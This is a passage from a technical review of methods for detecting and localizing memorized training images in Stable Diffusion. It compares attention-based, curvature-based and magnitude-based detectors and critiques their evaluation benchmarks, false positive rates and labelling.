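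### How variation elsewhere hides a copy

*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4 that copy the same part of a training image and differ slightly elsewhere. Only some of them have an SSCD similarity above 0.5, the usual cutoff, so the rest are not counted as copies.

SSCD seems to miss partial copies more because of the cutoff than because of the scores it assigns. Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand and compared each with 498 known memorized images, keeping the highest SSCD score. Template copies nearly always scored higher than images that copied nothing (AUC 0.992), but a cutoff of 0.5 classified only 66% of these images correctly. A lower cutoff might therefore find most partial copies, if the training images to compare against are already known.

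The length of the text-conditional noise prediction has a similar weakness, because regions where the prompt has little effect add little to the length. In the plots by Chen and colleagues, partial copies have smaller values than whole-image copies, and their values overlap more with those of normal images. When the detector misses a copy, any remedy that it triggers never starts.

### Bright ending

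Chen and colleagues looked for the copied region in the cross-attention maps, which show how much attention each image position gives to each token. At the last denoising step, the end token's map is normally almost black, with only faint edges and scattered points. By then the picture is settled and most of the attention goes to the start embedding. When the model has copied part of a training image, the end token's map is bright over the copied region and dark elsewhere, a pattern Chen and colleagues call the *bright ending*. They take the map from the first two cross-attention layers that work at the full 64 × 64 resolution.

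The test of this pattern used 9,600 images, 16 for each of 300 memorized and 300 normal prompts. The memorized prompts came from the 500 candidates, excluding those that seemed unlikely to produce copies. Attention to the end token was close to zero for normal images and much higher for copies. It was higher for whole-image copies than for partial ones, as one would expect if the high attention occurs in the copied region.

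Kim and No found that the padding embeddings next to the end token also light up, as expected in v1.4, where the padding repeats the end token. The end token's map therefore shows only part of a signal spread across many positions, and its brightness may depend on how much padding follows the prompt.

### Weighting the magnitude by the map

The map can serve as a mask for Wen and colleagues' metric. With $m$ for the attention map and $\circ$ for multiplication position by position, the weighted score is

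$$\text{LD}=\frac{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big)\circ m\big\|_2}{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of values in the mask. A perfectly even mask changes nothing, since it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A mask that is bright over the copied region gives that region more weight.

Chen and colleagues scored individual images, rather than prompts, against hand labels because a memorized prompt can also produce images that copy nothing. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR, on v1.4.

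| Steps averaged | Partial copies, plain | Partial copies, weighted | Whole copies, plain | Whole copies, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 / 0.629 | 0.943 / 0.731 | 0.979 / 0.934 | 0.981 / 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.989 / 0.953 | 0.995 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.990 / 0.560 | 0.996 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 1.000 |

The mask helps most at 50 steps, where it raises the share of partial copies detected from 56.0% to 92.6%. But the plain metric already detects 95.3% when averaged over only the first ten steps. Against that baseline, the mask cuts the share of missed copies from 4.7% to 1.5%, a useful but much smaller gain. The mask also requires a finished image, since the map comes from the last step. Even the one-step score needs a complete run, which takes about two seconds on a consumer graphics card, so the weighted score cannot stop a copy before it forms.

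The formula also gives uneven masks higher scores, wherever their bright spots are. Suppose the prompt affects only a quarter of the latent, with equal strength throughout that quarter. The plain length is then half that of a whole-image copy. With a mask of 1 in that quarter and 0 elsewhere, the weighted score is twice that of a whole-image copy, because the denominator falls to a quarter. A patchy mask on a normal image would raise its score too. The plots show little change in the scores of normal images, so their faint maps must be fairly even.

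To reduce copying, Chen and colleagues used the weighted score in Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment, both to decide when to adjust the embedding and as the quantity to reduce. For partial copies at the mildest setting, similarity to the training image fell twice as far as with the plain score, and the CLIP score fell less than half as much. Results for whole-image copies hardly changed. Since the decision rule and the objective changed together, the comparison does not show which change helped.

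The mask helps much less in measuring copying after an image has been generated. On partial copies, SSCD alone had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed copies and false alarms) of 0.940. Adding ordinary pixel distance for images below the 0.5 cutoff raised the score to 0.991, and restricting that distance to the masked region raised it to 0.995.

### Variance that collapses in some places

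Kim and Lee start from how an image can vary. Two images of 64 × 64 pixels could each have 64 independent directions of change. In the first, those directions spread over the whole image, as changes of pose or lighting would. In the second, they all lie within a single 8 × 8 patch, and the other 4,032 pixels are fixed. The local intrinsic dimension that Ross and colleagues estimate is 64 for both images, but only the second looks like a template.

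A partial copy is then a collapse of variance at particular coordinates. The diagonal of the Hessian gives the curvature at each coordinate separately, so Kim and Lee build their map from

$$\Delta h_i=\big[-H(x_t,e_p)\big]_{ii}-\big[-H(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big]_{ii}$$

and add up the four latent values at each position. The second term removes curvature that the region would have anyway, such as that of a plain background.

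Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, explain why plain regions can be mistaken for copied ones. Let $J_{ij}$ be the effect of noisy input $j$ on denoised output $i$. In terms of the Hessian, $J=I+(1-\bar\alpha_t)H$. On a plain wall of $N$ pixels, a good denoiser averages the pixels, so each input has a weight of about $1/N$. In a copied region the output is fixed whatever the input, so every weight is zero. The diagonal entry $J_{ii}$ is therefore close to zero in both cases, which makes the curvature high. The row sum distinguishes them, because it is close to 1 on the wall and close to 0 in the copy.

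Kim and Lee use the prediction without a prompt as their baseline because it has to cover the whole training set and so fits any single image more loosely. A less-trained version of the same model can also serve as the baseline. They illustrate this with a small network trained on 10,000 points in two dimensions, 0.5% of them in a tight cluster that stands in for a duplicated image. After 20,000 training updates the network already generated points from the cluster, but the curvature there kept rising until training ended at 60,000, while the curvature on the ordinary data soon levelled off. This may be why v2.0 works as a baseline for v2.1 even though v2.0 already copies some images.

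The *score-difference proxy* is the squared difference, at each coordinate, between the scores with and without the prompt. It takes less compute but is noisier, and the noise matters more for a map than for a single number averaged over the image.

### Testing the maps against known templates

Chen and colleagues had judged their masks by how much the masks improved detection and mitigation. Kim and Lee compared masks directly with true masks, using templates for which Webster had marked the region that stays the same across near-duplicate training images. For each generated image, they divided the area covered by both the map and the true mask by the area covered by at least one of them. This ratio, the *intersection over union*, is 1 for a perfect match. For a normal image the true mask is empty, so the score is 1 if the map marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one pixel. The mixed v1.4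 test contains equal numbers of template copies, whole-image copies and normal images.

| Map | v1.4, templates | v1.4, mixed | v2.1, templates | v2.1, templates and normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire picture marked | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.325 |
| Bright ending | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Curvature with the prompt | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.500 |
| Same, minus curvature without the prompt | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.866 |
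| Same, minus curvature in a less-trained model | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Squared score difference, with and without the prompt | 0.830 | 0.918 | 0.785 | 0.794 |

Raw curvature is hardly better than marking the entire picture as copied, but subtracting a baseline makes it accurate. On v1.4, both curvature differences clearly beat bright ending. On v2.1, bright ending is nearly as good for templates and better once normal images are added to the test. Its lead comes from the severe rule for empty masks, since the share of pixels classified correctly is almost equal for bright ending (0.978) and the curvature difference (0.980). Kim and Lee suggest that bright ending does well on v2.1 because most of those pictures contain large, simple floors, and that it marks too much when the uncopied region is complex.

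The v2.1 result may not be stable. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, repeated the test and got 0.794 instead of 0.933 for bright ending on v2.1 templates, and 0.693 instead of 0.751 on v1.4. Their figures for the curvature differences are close to Kim and Lee's, but they do not comment on the discrepancy for bright ending. It is also unclear why the method should work on version 2 at all. *You Don't Need All That Attention* found that on v2.0 the end token gets no more attention in template copies than in normal images, even late in sampling. The map could still be informative if the attention falls on different places without increasing in total, or if the extra attention appears only in the two layers that Chen and colleagues use.

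In Kim and Lee's tests on v1.4 templates, the curvature difference became useful earlier in sampling with the less-trained baseline than with the unprompted one. The map that uses the unprompted baseline scored 0.561 at step 30 of 50, no better than marking everything, then 0.747 at step 40 and 0.920 at step 49. The map that uses the less-trained baseline already scored 0.843 at step 20 and 0.879 at step 30. Both maps were most accurate at step 49. Earlier in sampling, the noise limits how sharply the landscape can curve.

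Gu and colleagues average the difference over the last two steps and smooth it along the edges in the latent, which gives 0.942 on v1.4 templates and 0.957 on v2.1. One step alone already gives 0.936 on v1.4, so most of their improvement over Kim and Lee's unprompted baseline must come from other changes. Mahajan and colleagues get higher scores with row sums, 0.969 and 0.980, from step 15 of 50 and with no baseline. They estimate these sums by adding a tiny constant to one latent channel at a time, subtracting it in a second run, and comparing the predictions, which takes eight runs of the network in all. But some plain backgrounds in normal images also have low row sums at that step. On templates mixed with normal images, the map alone gives only 0.619 on v1.4. This rises to 0.975 when a detector first decides whether the image contains a copy, but tuning that detector requires labelled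 examples.

These scores are all somewhat optimistic because each map is scored at the threshold that works best on the test images. The maps are still useful for mitigation. When Mahajan and colleagues restricted Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment to the marked region, the share of copies fell from 20.5% to 9.0%, and perceptual change outside the region (where 0 means no change) fell from 0.708 to 0.158.

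### Foreground and background

A map of the copied region does not show how much the copy matters. Di and colleagues point out that a copied background pattern poses little legal risk, while a small copyrighted figure may pose a lot. Their measure, FB-Mem, therefore uses a segmentation network to split the generated image and the training image into foreground and background. It first compares the whole images, using structural similarity computed at several resolutions. If they match, it labels the generated image a verbatim copy. If not, it compares the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, and assigns the label for the first comparison that passes the threshold.

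One reason for using this similarity measure instead of SSCD is speed. It takes 24 seconds to compare one image with 500 training images, while SSCD takes more than five minutes. It was slightly better than SSCD at telling verbatim copies from templates (AUC 0.884 compared with 0.875) but slightly worse at telling templates from images with no copied content (0.962 compared with 0.992).

Many prompts matched several training images. With 20 images generated per prompt, the closest matches for a single prompt included up to 17 different training images. Di and colleagues conclude that individual generations combine content from several training images, but their count cannot show this because it matches each generated image only to the closest training image. The carpet prompts suggest a simpler explanation. When training images show the same room and differ only in the carpet, a small change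 in colour can change which one is closest, so some of the 17 could be one template counted repeatedly.

In the extended version of their paper, Di and colleagues generated 20 images for each of six Shaw Floors prompts with the same random seed. The prompts named different carpets, but all six gave nearly the same 20 pictures in the same order. The shared words seem to narrow the output to a family of rooms, and the starting noise then determines which one appears. In the posterior-mean account, such a prompt would divide its prior probability among many training images, and the noise would shift the weight toward one of them.

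Di and colleagues also tested which copies remain after neuron deactivation with NeMo, weight pruning with Wanda, and Wen and colleagues' method. Most of these removed over 90% of verbatim copies and most background copies, but many foreground copies remained. This fits NeMo's difficulty with templates. The number of remaining foreground copies is uncertain, however, because the algorithm, as printed, blanks out everything outside the region before comparing images. If two unrelated objects each fill a tenth of their pictures, at least 80% of the blanked images is identical. A prompt for a backpack should also still produce a backpack after mitigation, and its outline may resemble the one in the training image.

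### One carpet advertisement, measured each way

Suppose the model copies a training image of a furnished room exactly, except for a plain carpet that fills 40% of the picture and changes colour with the starting noise. Suppose also that the prompt affects the noise prediction equally at every copied position and not at all on the carpet. The table shows what each measure should give in this case.

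| Measure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| SSCD, compared with the paired photograph | Lower than for a whole copy, possibly under 0.5 |
| Length of the text-conditional noise prediction | 77% of the length for a whole copy |
| Same, weighted by an ideal bright-ending mask | 129% of the score for a whole copy |
| Curvature with the prompt | High over the room and the carpet |
| Curvature minus the unprompted baseline | High over the room, near zero on the carpet |
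| Row sum | Near 0 over the room, near 1 on the carpet |
| FB-Mem | Foreground copy, if the furniture matches |

The carpet has high raw curvature, even though its colour is the one thing free to change, because all its pixels change together and each is almost fully predictable from its neighbours. The FB-Mem result leaves out the walls, which are also copies, because they share the background with the carpet and the algorithm stops at the first match.

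Measured values are less clear-cut. In the images that Mahajan and colleagues examined on v1.4, the median row sum was 0.41 inside copied templates and 0.89 outside them.

### Two mechanisms, or one scale?

Whether template copying is a separate mechanism or just incomplete verbatim copying depends partly on the stage examined. Inside the copied region, the two look alike. Mahajan and colleagues found median row sums of 0.54 for matching verbatim copies, 0.58 for retrieval verbatims and 0.88 for normal images. The value for template copies was 0.41, whereas a weaker form of memorization should fall between verbatim copies and normal images. The sample was small, with ten images of each kind and seven retrieval cases. The two humps in the distribution of text-conditional magnitudes are also consistent with the two kinds of copying being alike inside the copied region, since a smaller copied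 area could account for the lower hump.

Some cases are intermediate. Webster classed one prompt as matching verbatim, but Chen and colleagues show an image generated from it that copies only part of the training image. Di and colleagues found that images from the same prompt can be different types of copy, though a small change in similarity can move an image from one of their categories to another.

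Exact copies and templates seem to differ in what triggers them. Exact copies draw more attention to the end and padding positions, while templates draw more to the words, but the phrases that template captions share could explain this without a second mechanism. NeMo's higher neuron counts for templates are only weak evidence of a second mechanism, because the counts change so much with the search settings.

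For now, the best interpretation is that partial and full copies lie on a single scale of copied area, while how a caption triggers a copy depends on how many other captions resemble it. To separate the two factors, researchers could fine-tune a model on families of images in which the varying part grows from nothing to most of the picture, once with captions that share a phrase and once with unrelated captions. If attention depended on the captions regardless of the size of the varying part, templates would not need a separate mechanism.

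## How reliably internal signals detect memorization

Most detectors built on internal signals reach an AUC above 0.95 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and several reach 0.99. These figures measure how well a detector's score ranks Webster's candidate prompts above a few hundred prompts from other sources. They don't show how many copies the detector would catch among the prompts users type, or how many of its alarms would be correct, which someone running an image service needs to know.

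### The same detectors in different tests

The table compares different groups' tests of the main detectors, all run with one starting noise per prompt. Each result is the AUC followed by the true positive rate (TPR) at the false positive rate (FPR) in the fourth column. "Version 2" means v2.0, except that Huang and colleagues used v2.1 and Kim, Park and colleagues used a variant called Stable Diffusion 2 Base.

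| Detector | Tested by | Steps scored | FPR | v1.4 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-conditional magnitude | Wen and colleagues | First of 50 | 1% | 0.960 / 0.760 | not tested |
| | Ren and colleagues | First of 50 | 3% | 0.966 / 0.835 | 0.922 / 0.580 |
| | Jeon and colleagues | First of 50 | 1% | 0.976 / 0.896 | 0.948 / 0.739 |
| | Huang and colleagues | First 3 of 50 | 1% | 0.988 / 0.916 | 0.975 / 0.448 |
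| | Huang and colleagues | All 50 | 1% | 0.983 / 0.914 | 0.975 / 0.959 |
| | Kim, Park and colleagues | First of 1,000 | 1% | 0.937 / 0.771 | 0.977 / 0.822 |
| | Kim, Park and colleagues | Last of 1,000 | 1% | 0.972 / 0.909 | 0.996 / 0.967 |
| Hessian product | Jeon and colleagues | First of 50 | 1% | 0.987 / 0.908 | 0.959 / 0.740 |
| | Huang and colleagues | First 3 of 50 | 1% | 0.978 / 0.848 | 0.943 / 0.630 |
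| | Kim, Park and colleagues | First of 1,000 | 1% | 0.962 / 0.856 | 0.969 / 0.562 |
| | Kim, Park and colleagues | Last of 1,000 | 1% | 0.970 / 0.874 | 0.897 / 0.001 |
| Attention score $D$ | Ren and colleagues | Whole run | 3% | 0.9998 / 0.997 | 0.978 / 0.881 |
| | Huang and colleagues | Whole run | 1% | 0.966 / 0.622 | 0.934 / 0.457 |
| | Jeon and colleagues | Whole run | 1% | 0.606 / 0.000 | 0.809 / 0.000 |
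| Length and cosine | Asthana and Belagiannis | No denoising | 1% | 0.994 / 0.935 | 0.953 / 0.791 |
| Latent update | Huang and colleagues | First 3 of 50 | 1% | 0.988 / 0.922 | 0.962 / 0.425 |
| Velocity | Kim, Park and colleagues | Last of 1,000 | 1% | 0.982 / 0.905 | 0.988 / 0.927 |

At the first step on v1.4, some papers find that the text-conditional magnitude detects between 76% and 90% of memorized prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* reports 34% for the same metric. These differences between papers are larger than most of the differences between detectors within one paper.

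The attention score varies the most. Jeon and colleagues attributed its collapse in their test to the original normal prompts, which GPT-4 had written and which were similar to one another. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also used mixed prompts, from Lexica, COCO and GPT-4, and still got an AUC of 0.966. Huang and colleagues left out only one source from Jeon and colleagues' mix, the game-monster captions. Either those captions account for most of the drop, or the two groups computed the score differently.

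A detector can have a high AUC and still find few memorized prompts at a low false positive rate. On v2.1, the magnitude has an AUC of 0.975 over both three steps and fifty, but it detects 44.8% of memorized prompts with three steps and 95.9% with fifty. Suppose a detector ranks every memorized prompt above 494 of 500 normal prompts and below the other six. Its AUC is 494/500, or 0.988. At a 1% false positive rate it may raise only five false alarms, so the threshold must exclude at least one of those six prompts. That also excludes every memorized prompt, so the detector finds none of them. The Hessian product comes close to this at the last step on Stable Diffusion 2 Base, with an AUC of 0.897 and a TPR of 0.1%.

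Some published improvements correspond to only a few more detected prompts. Asthana and Belagiannis copied the older detectors' accuracies from Jeon and colleagues and measured only those detectors' speed. On v2.0, their own metric detected 79.1% of memorized prompts on average over three seeds, but 74.9% in their ablation experiments. The test had 219 memorized prompts, so the lower result exceeds the copied 73.9% for the plain magnitude by about two prompts.

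The methods also perform more similarly as the number of starting noises grows. With eight noises and three steps on v1.4, Huang and colleagues detected 495 of the 500 candidates with the latent update, 496 with the text-conditional magnitude and 497 with the Hessian product. This takes 24 sampling steps per prompt, about half as many as generating one finished image. These scores are too close to rank the detectors, because a few mislabelled prompts could decide the order.

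### What the memorized prompts contain

Mislabelled prompts are common. Only about two-thirds of the 500 candidates have a confirmed type, and 86 are labelled as verbatim matches. Kim and No present candidates whose outputs look degraded or are unrelated to the paired training image. These candidates include "33 Screenshots of Musicians in Videogames" and an advertisement for a six-pack of furnace filters.

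The standard detection test counts every flagged candidate prompt as correct without checking whether it produced a copy. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest how much this matters. They generated one image per candidate prompt with no mitigation, and 57.4% of the images, or about 287 of 500, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to the training image. In their detection test, the text-conditional magnitude flagged 457 of the same prompts from one starting noise each. At least 170 of the flagged prompts therefore gave no copy by that standard, although the two tests used different samplers. Many of the 170 may still have copied part of the image, or all of a different one, since SSCD against a single paired image misses both.

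The underlying problem is that images are labelled by their prompts, not by whether they are copies. Kim, Park and colleagues acknowledge that they labelled each image by the category of its prompt and did not verify that it replicated anything. Under such labels, when a memorized prompt produces a new image and a detector correctly does not flag it, the result is counted as an error.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by labelling individual images from v1.4 by hand, and the text-conditional magnitude still detected memorization very well over the first ten steps. This result is the best reason to think that the high scores on v1.4 reflect real copying and not just noisy labels. However, they had first removed prompts that seemed unlikely to produce copies, which made the task easier.

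Larger and cleaner sets of memorized prompts exist. MemBench has 3,000 prompts for version 1, not divided by type. Kim and No filtered a subset of these, keeping only prompts that reproduced a single training image and whose outputs from ten different starting noises had a similarity of at least 0.5 to that image. This left 372 prompts, and adding Webster's 86 matching verbatim prompts brought the total to 458. They call 0.5 the most rigorous threshold in use. That threshold is strict for judging a remedy, because more of the images generated after the remedy count as copies, but lenient for choosing memorized prompts, where others require 0.7.

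Kim and No used the 458 prompts to test remedies, not detectors. For testing detectors, the set would have much more reliable labels than Webster's 500. It would also be an easier test, because the filter removes prompts that produce copies from only some starting noises and most of those that copy only part of an image.

The standard set for version 2 has 219 prompts, of which Kim and No count 4 as verbatim matches and 215 as templates. Most of the prompts begin with "Shaw Floors", so a score that reacts only to one brand's carpet captions would do very well on this set.

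### What the normal prompts contain

Papers usually assume that the normal prompts they compare with memorized ones are not themselves memorized. Wen and colleagues took 500 of their 2,000 normal prompts from LAION, Stable Diffusion's own training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that 1.88% of images generated from random LAION captions closely matched a training image, at least in part. At that rate, about nine of the 500 captions would produce such a match. A 1% false positive rate allows 20 false alarms among the 2,000 prompts, so a sizeable share of these could be correct detections, which would make the published scores slightly too low.

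Differences in style have the opposite effect, and not only with GPT-4's prompts. COCO captions are plain sentences, and Lexica prompts often string together phrases such as "trending on artstation", so a detector could distinguish either group from Webster's headlines and product names by length, vocabulary or punctuation. Kim and No reduced the mismatch when they tested whether their remedy harms ordinary images. They took 500 prompts each from COCO, Lexica and LAION, and kept only those with 5 to 40 tokens, no web addresses and no characters outside basic English text. Memorized prompts for version 1 have between 4 and 38 tokens, so the lengths roughly match, but headlines and COCO captions still differ in style.

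The small number of normal prompts also makes the false positive rate (FPR) uncertain. Five false alarms among 500 prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Two papers that both report a true positive rate "at 1% FPR" may therefore use quite different thresholds.

In most tests, researchers also set the threshold on the same normal prompts that they use to report the result, whereas an operator has to set it in advance. Huang and colleagues set thresholds in advance when they compared remedies, using a separate sample of LAION captions for each detector and applying the remedy only when the detector fired. The detector for Ren and colleagues' attention remedy apparently never fired on a version of v1.4 fine-tuned to memorize 200 images. The results matched those with no remedy to three decimal places on every measure, and 54.5% of the images were copies in both cases.

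### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose a detector catches 95% of memorized prompts with a 1% false positive rate, and one prompt in 10,000 is memorized. A million prompts then include 100 memorized ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of prompts that are memorized,

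$$\text{share of correct alarms}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

The result depends mainly on $\pi$, whose value for ordinary users is unknown. The table applies the same detector to two published rates and the example above.

| Share of prompts memorized | Basis | Correct alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms correct |
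|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88% | Random LAION captions, including partial copies (Somepalli and colleagues) | 17,860 | 9,812 | 65% |
| 1 in 3,200 | Most duplicated captions, near-exact copies only (Carlini and colleagues) | 297 | 9,997 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The first two rates differ by a factor of 60, mostly because the researchers used different definitions of a copy. Both rates were measured using training captions as prompts. Users rarely type those captions word for word, so their prompts probably produce copies less often.

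If one prompt in 10,000 is memorized, a detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of its alarms to be correct. The tests described here use between 500 and 2,000 normal prompts, which is too few to establish a rate that low. Doing so with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 normal prompts, even if the detector raised no false alarms.

Whether a low share of correct alarms matters depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the request, 1% of users are wrongly refused a picture. If it switches on a mild remedy, those users get a slightly different picture. If it triggers a slower check, the detector is useful despite the false alarms, because memorized prompts are about 94 times more common among flagged prompts than among all prompts. Webster used a one-step score to select prompts for a slower check.

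### Alarms during sampling with a guaranteed error rate

A service could also score the image at every step and stop as soon as the signal looks suspicious. But each step is another chance for a false alarm. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 18 steps, about 17% of normal runs would trigger at least one. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the chance of any false alarm during a run below a chosen level $\alpha$ and needs no prompt.

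At each step $t$, the method computes one number from the network. Depending on the version, this is either the trace of the network's derivative, which is related to the sharpness of the probability landscape, or the standard deviation of activations in one layer, which is Zhang and colleagues' measure of spikiness. A small recurrent network, trained on runs with known outcomes, turns all the numbers so far into a score $\hat q_t$ between 0 and 1.

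The guarantee comes from the way they set the threshold. They take $n$ normal runs that played no part in training and record the highest score in each:

$$Z_i=\max_t\,\hat q_t^{(i)}$$

They sort these values from smallest to largest and use the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold for every step. With $n=383$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 365th value. If a new normal run comes from the same source as the other 383, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 384 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 19, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 19/384, or 4.9%. This holds for any distribution of scores, however the scores within a run depend on one another.

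The Bonferroni correction, a simpler method, gives each of the 18 steps its own threshold at level $\alpha/18$. It also keeps the total false-alarm rate below $\alpha$, but it is stricter than necessary because scores at neighbouring steps tend to be high together. For $\alpha=0.05$, it needs at least 359 normal runs, compared with 19 when calibrating the highest score.

Jing and colleagues tested both on a model without text input, trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 extra copies of each of 100 images. The noise level falls from 80 to 0.002 during sampling, so a decision made at a higher noise level comes earlier.

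| Statistic | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Mean noise level at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative trace | Per step | 0.021 | 0.994 | 5.3 |
| Derivative trace | Highest score | 0.044 | 0.998 | 5.4 |
| Activation spread | Per step | 0.017 | 0.994 | 4.9 |
| Activation spread | Highest score | 0.050 | 0.996 | 7.7 |

A noise level of 5.3 corresponds to step 8 of 18, so the typical alarm seems to come before the halfway point. It may actually come somewhat later, because a few alarms at very high noise levels would raise the average a lot. A detector that checks only once, at a fixed step, must check later to catch as many copies.

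These true positive rates come from an easy version of the task. Jing and colleagues generated 25,000 images and compared each with the training set. They counted 2,881 as memorized (SSCD above 0.9) and 5,104 as normal (below 0.5), and left out the 17,015 in between. More than two-thirds of the generated images are therefore outside both the test and the guarantee. They did label each run by its own final image, and they did keep all copies of one training image in the same part of the data, so the scoring network could not do well on the test by recognizing images it had been trained on.

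Applying the guarantee to Stable Diffusion would be harder. The calibration runs would have to come from the same mix of prompts as the runs being checked, and users' prompts change over time. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be far too high when copies are rare. The method would need at least 9,999 normal runs for calibration to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

### Inputs other than the original caption

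The comparisons above use the original captions, so they do not show whether detectors also work on paraphrases. A detector should flag the paraphrases that still produce copies and no others. Zhao and colleagues provide encouraging evidence from a single prompt: a paraphrase led to much less copying than the original, and the end token's share of attention also fell in much of the U-Net.

These tests also leave out adversarial embeddings, which come from optimization instead of words. An embedding that leads to the same image from any starting noise has to steer the prediction strongly, so its text-conditional magnitude should be large. The magnitude should also be large for images the model hasn't memorized, because the embeddings that Kowalczuk and colleagues optimized for ordinary COCO photographs must steer the prediction just as strongly. If a detector flagged an optimized embedding,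 that would therefore show that the embedding determines the image, not that the model had stored it.

Someone could also search for embeddings that reproduce an image while keeping the signal low. Indirect evidence suggests this can work against a detector that uses only the first step. Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment lowers the first-step magnitude, but in Kim and No's tests on MemBench, the resulting images stayed close to the originals on average. Some of these embeddings may still have produced a large magnitude, though, because the optimizer can stop before it reaches its target. The risk mainly concerns services that accept embeddings from users, since anyone who has the model's weights can leave the detector out.

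### Detecting a copy from the image alone

Sometimes only the image is available, as when a photographer finds a suspicious picture online or a company wants to check its own photographs against a released model. Asthana and Belagiannis point to work by Jiang and colleagues on this task and argue that the task needs signals that work at low noise, since a finished image contains almost no noise. Asthana and Belagiannis's own metric would not work because it compares predictions with and without the prompt, which is missing here.

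Two of the signals covered earlier need neither a prompt nor a search through the training data: the spread of activations that Zhang and colleagues measured, and Ross and colleagues' estimate of the number of directions in which an image can vary. Both require access to the weights, because the investigator has to encode the image, add a little noise and run the network on the result.

A positive result would be weaker evidence of memorization than a reproduced copy, because simple images, like memorized ones, have few directions of variation. A network might also respond unusually to a picture that no ordinary prompt produces. The investigator could then search for an adversarial embedding and count the updates needed to find it, since memorized images need far fewer than ordinary ones.

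### Version 2 and newer models

Researchers differ on how much version 2 of Stable Diffusion memorizes, mostly because they define memorization differently. Kim and No write that v2.1 shows almost no exact copying. Others test detectors on 219 "memorized prompts" for the same version, but nearly all of these are templates. Using stricter filters, Zhao and colleagues kept 96 prompts whose outputs had a similarity above 0.7 to the training image, and Kowalczuk and colleagues kept 32.

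Version 2 does have memorized prompts, but a detection score on it provides almost no information about exact copies. The specific release also matters, because the same 219 prompts serve as the memorized set for both v2.0 and v2.1, and a prompt that produces a copy in one may not do so in the other.

Detectors have rarely been tested on models other than v1.4. On v1.5, which is very similar, Huang and colleagues found that the text-conditional magnitude over three steps detected 83.6% of the candidates with one noise and 97.6% with four. Asthana and Belagiannis tested their metric on Realistic Vision v5.1, a model fine-tuned from version 1, using only prompts that Webster had labelled as matching verbatim. The AUC was 0.967 and the TPR 77.8%, compared with 0.994 and 93.5% on v1.4. Using four noises instead of one lowered the TPR slightly, to 75.6%. The drop from v1.4 is clear, even though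 the two models are closely related and exact copies should be the easiest cases to detect.

No comparable test exists for transformer-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Kim and No write that researchers have not systematically examined either model for memorization, and Asthana and Belagiannis say they left out Stable Diffusion 3 because no memorized prompts are known for it. The two small experiments on that model reused Webster's 500 prompts, and fewer than 40 of them gave a similarity above even 0.3. This does not show that Stable Diffusion 3 memorizes little, because Webster found those prompts by using Stable Diffusion 1 to search the captions of its own training data. A different model trained on different data could have memorized other images.

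The detectors would also need changes. A threshold on the entropy of the fourth cross-attention layer has no direct counterpart in a network that processes text and image together. The text-conditional magnitude carries over more easily if the model can still make a prediction for an empty prompt, but its normal range would need remeasuring.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

A better test would start with a new search for copies on the model in question, without using the signal under test. Webster's one-step search favours detectors that measure nearly the same thing as the search itself. Generating many images per caption and looking for repeats, as Carlini and colleagues did, avoids this bias but takes far more compute. The test would then label each image as a whole copy, a partial copy or no copy after comparing it with the whole training set, not just with the image paired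 with its prompt.

Tests of a memorization detector should take their normal prompts from the same websites as the memorized ones and check both sets for copying in the same way. If a carpet advertisement's caption that produces a copied image is matched with one that does not, the detector cannot separate them just by recognizing carpet advertisements. Related captions should stay together when the data are split, because tuning a threshold on some "Shaw Floors" prompts and testing it on the rest could inflate the measured accuracy.

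Two controls would show how much of a detector's score comes from the style of the prompts. The first is a classifier that uses only the text of the prompts. If it also reaches an AUC of 0.95, the test set is too easy. The second is to run the detector with the same prompts on a model that does not reproduce those images. A detector of memorization should then fail to separate the two groups of prompts, while one that responds to headlines and product names would still separate them.

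The threshold should be set on separate data, and the test should include enough normal prompts to measure the false positive rate that the intended use requires. Tens of thousands would be enough for a rate near one in 10,000. Wen and colleagues report that detection from the first step of one image takes 0.2 seconds, so a single graphics card could test 30,000 prompts in under two hours. Checking that those prompts are normal would take much longer, which is probably the main reason nobody has run such a test on Stable Diffusion.
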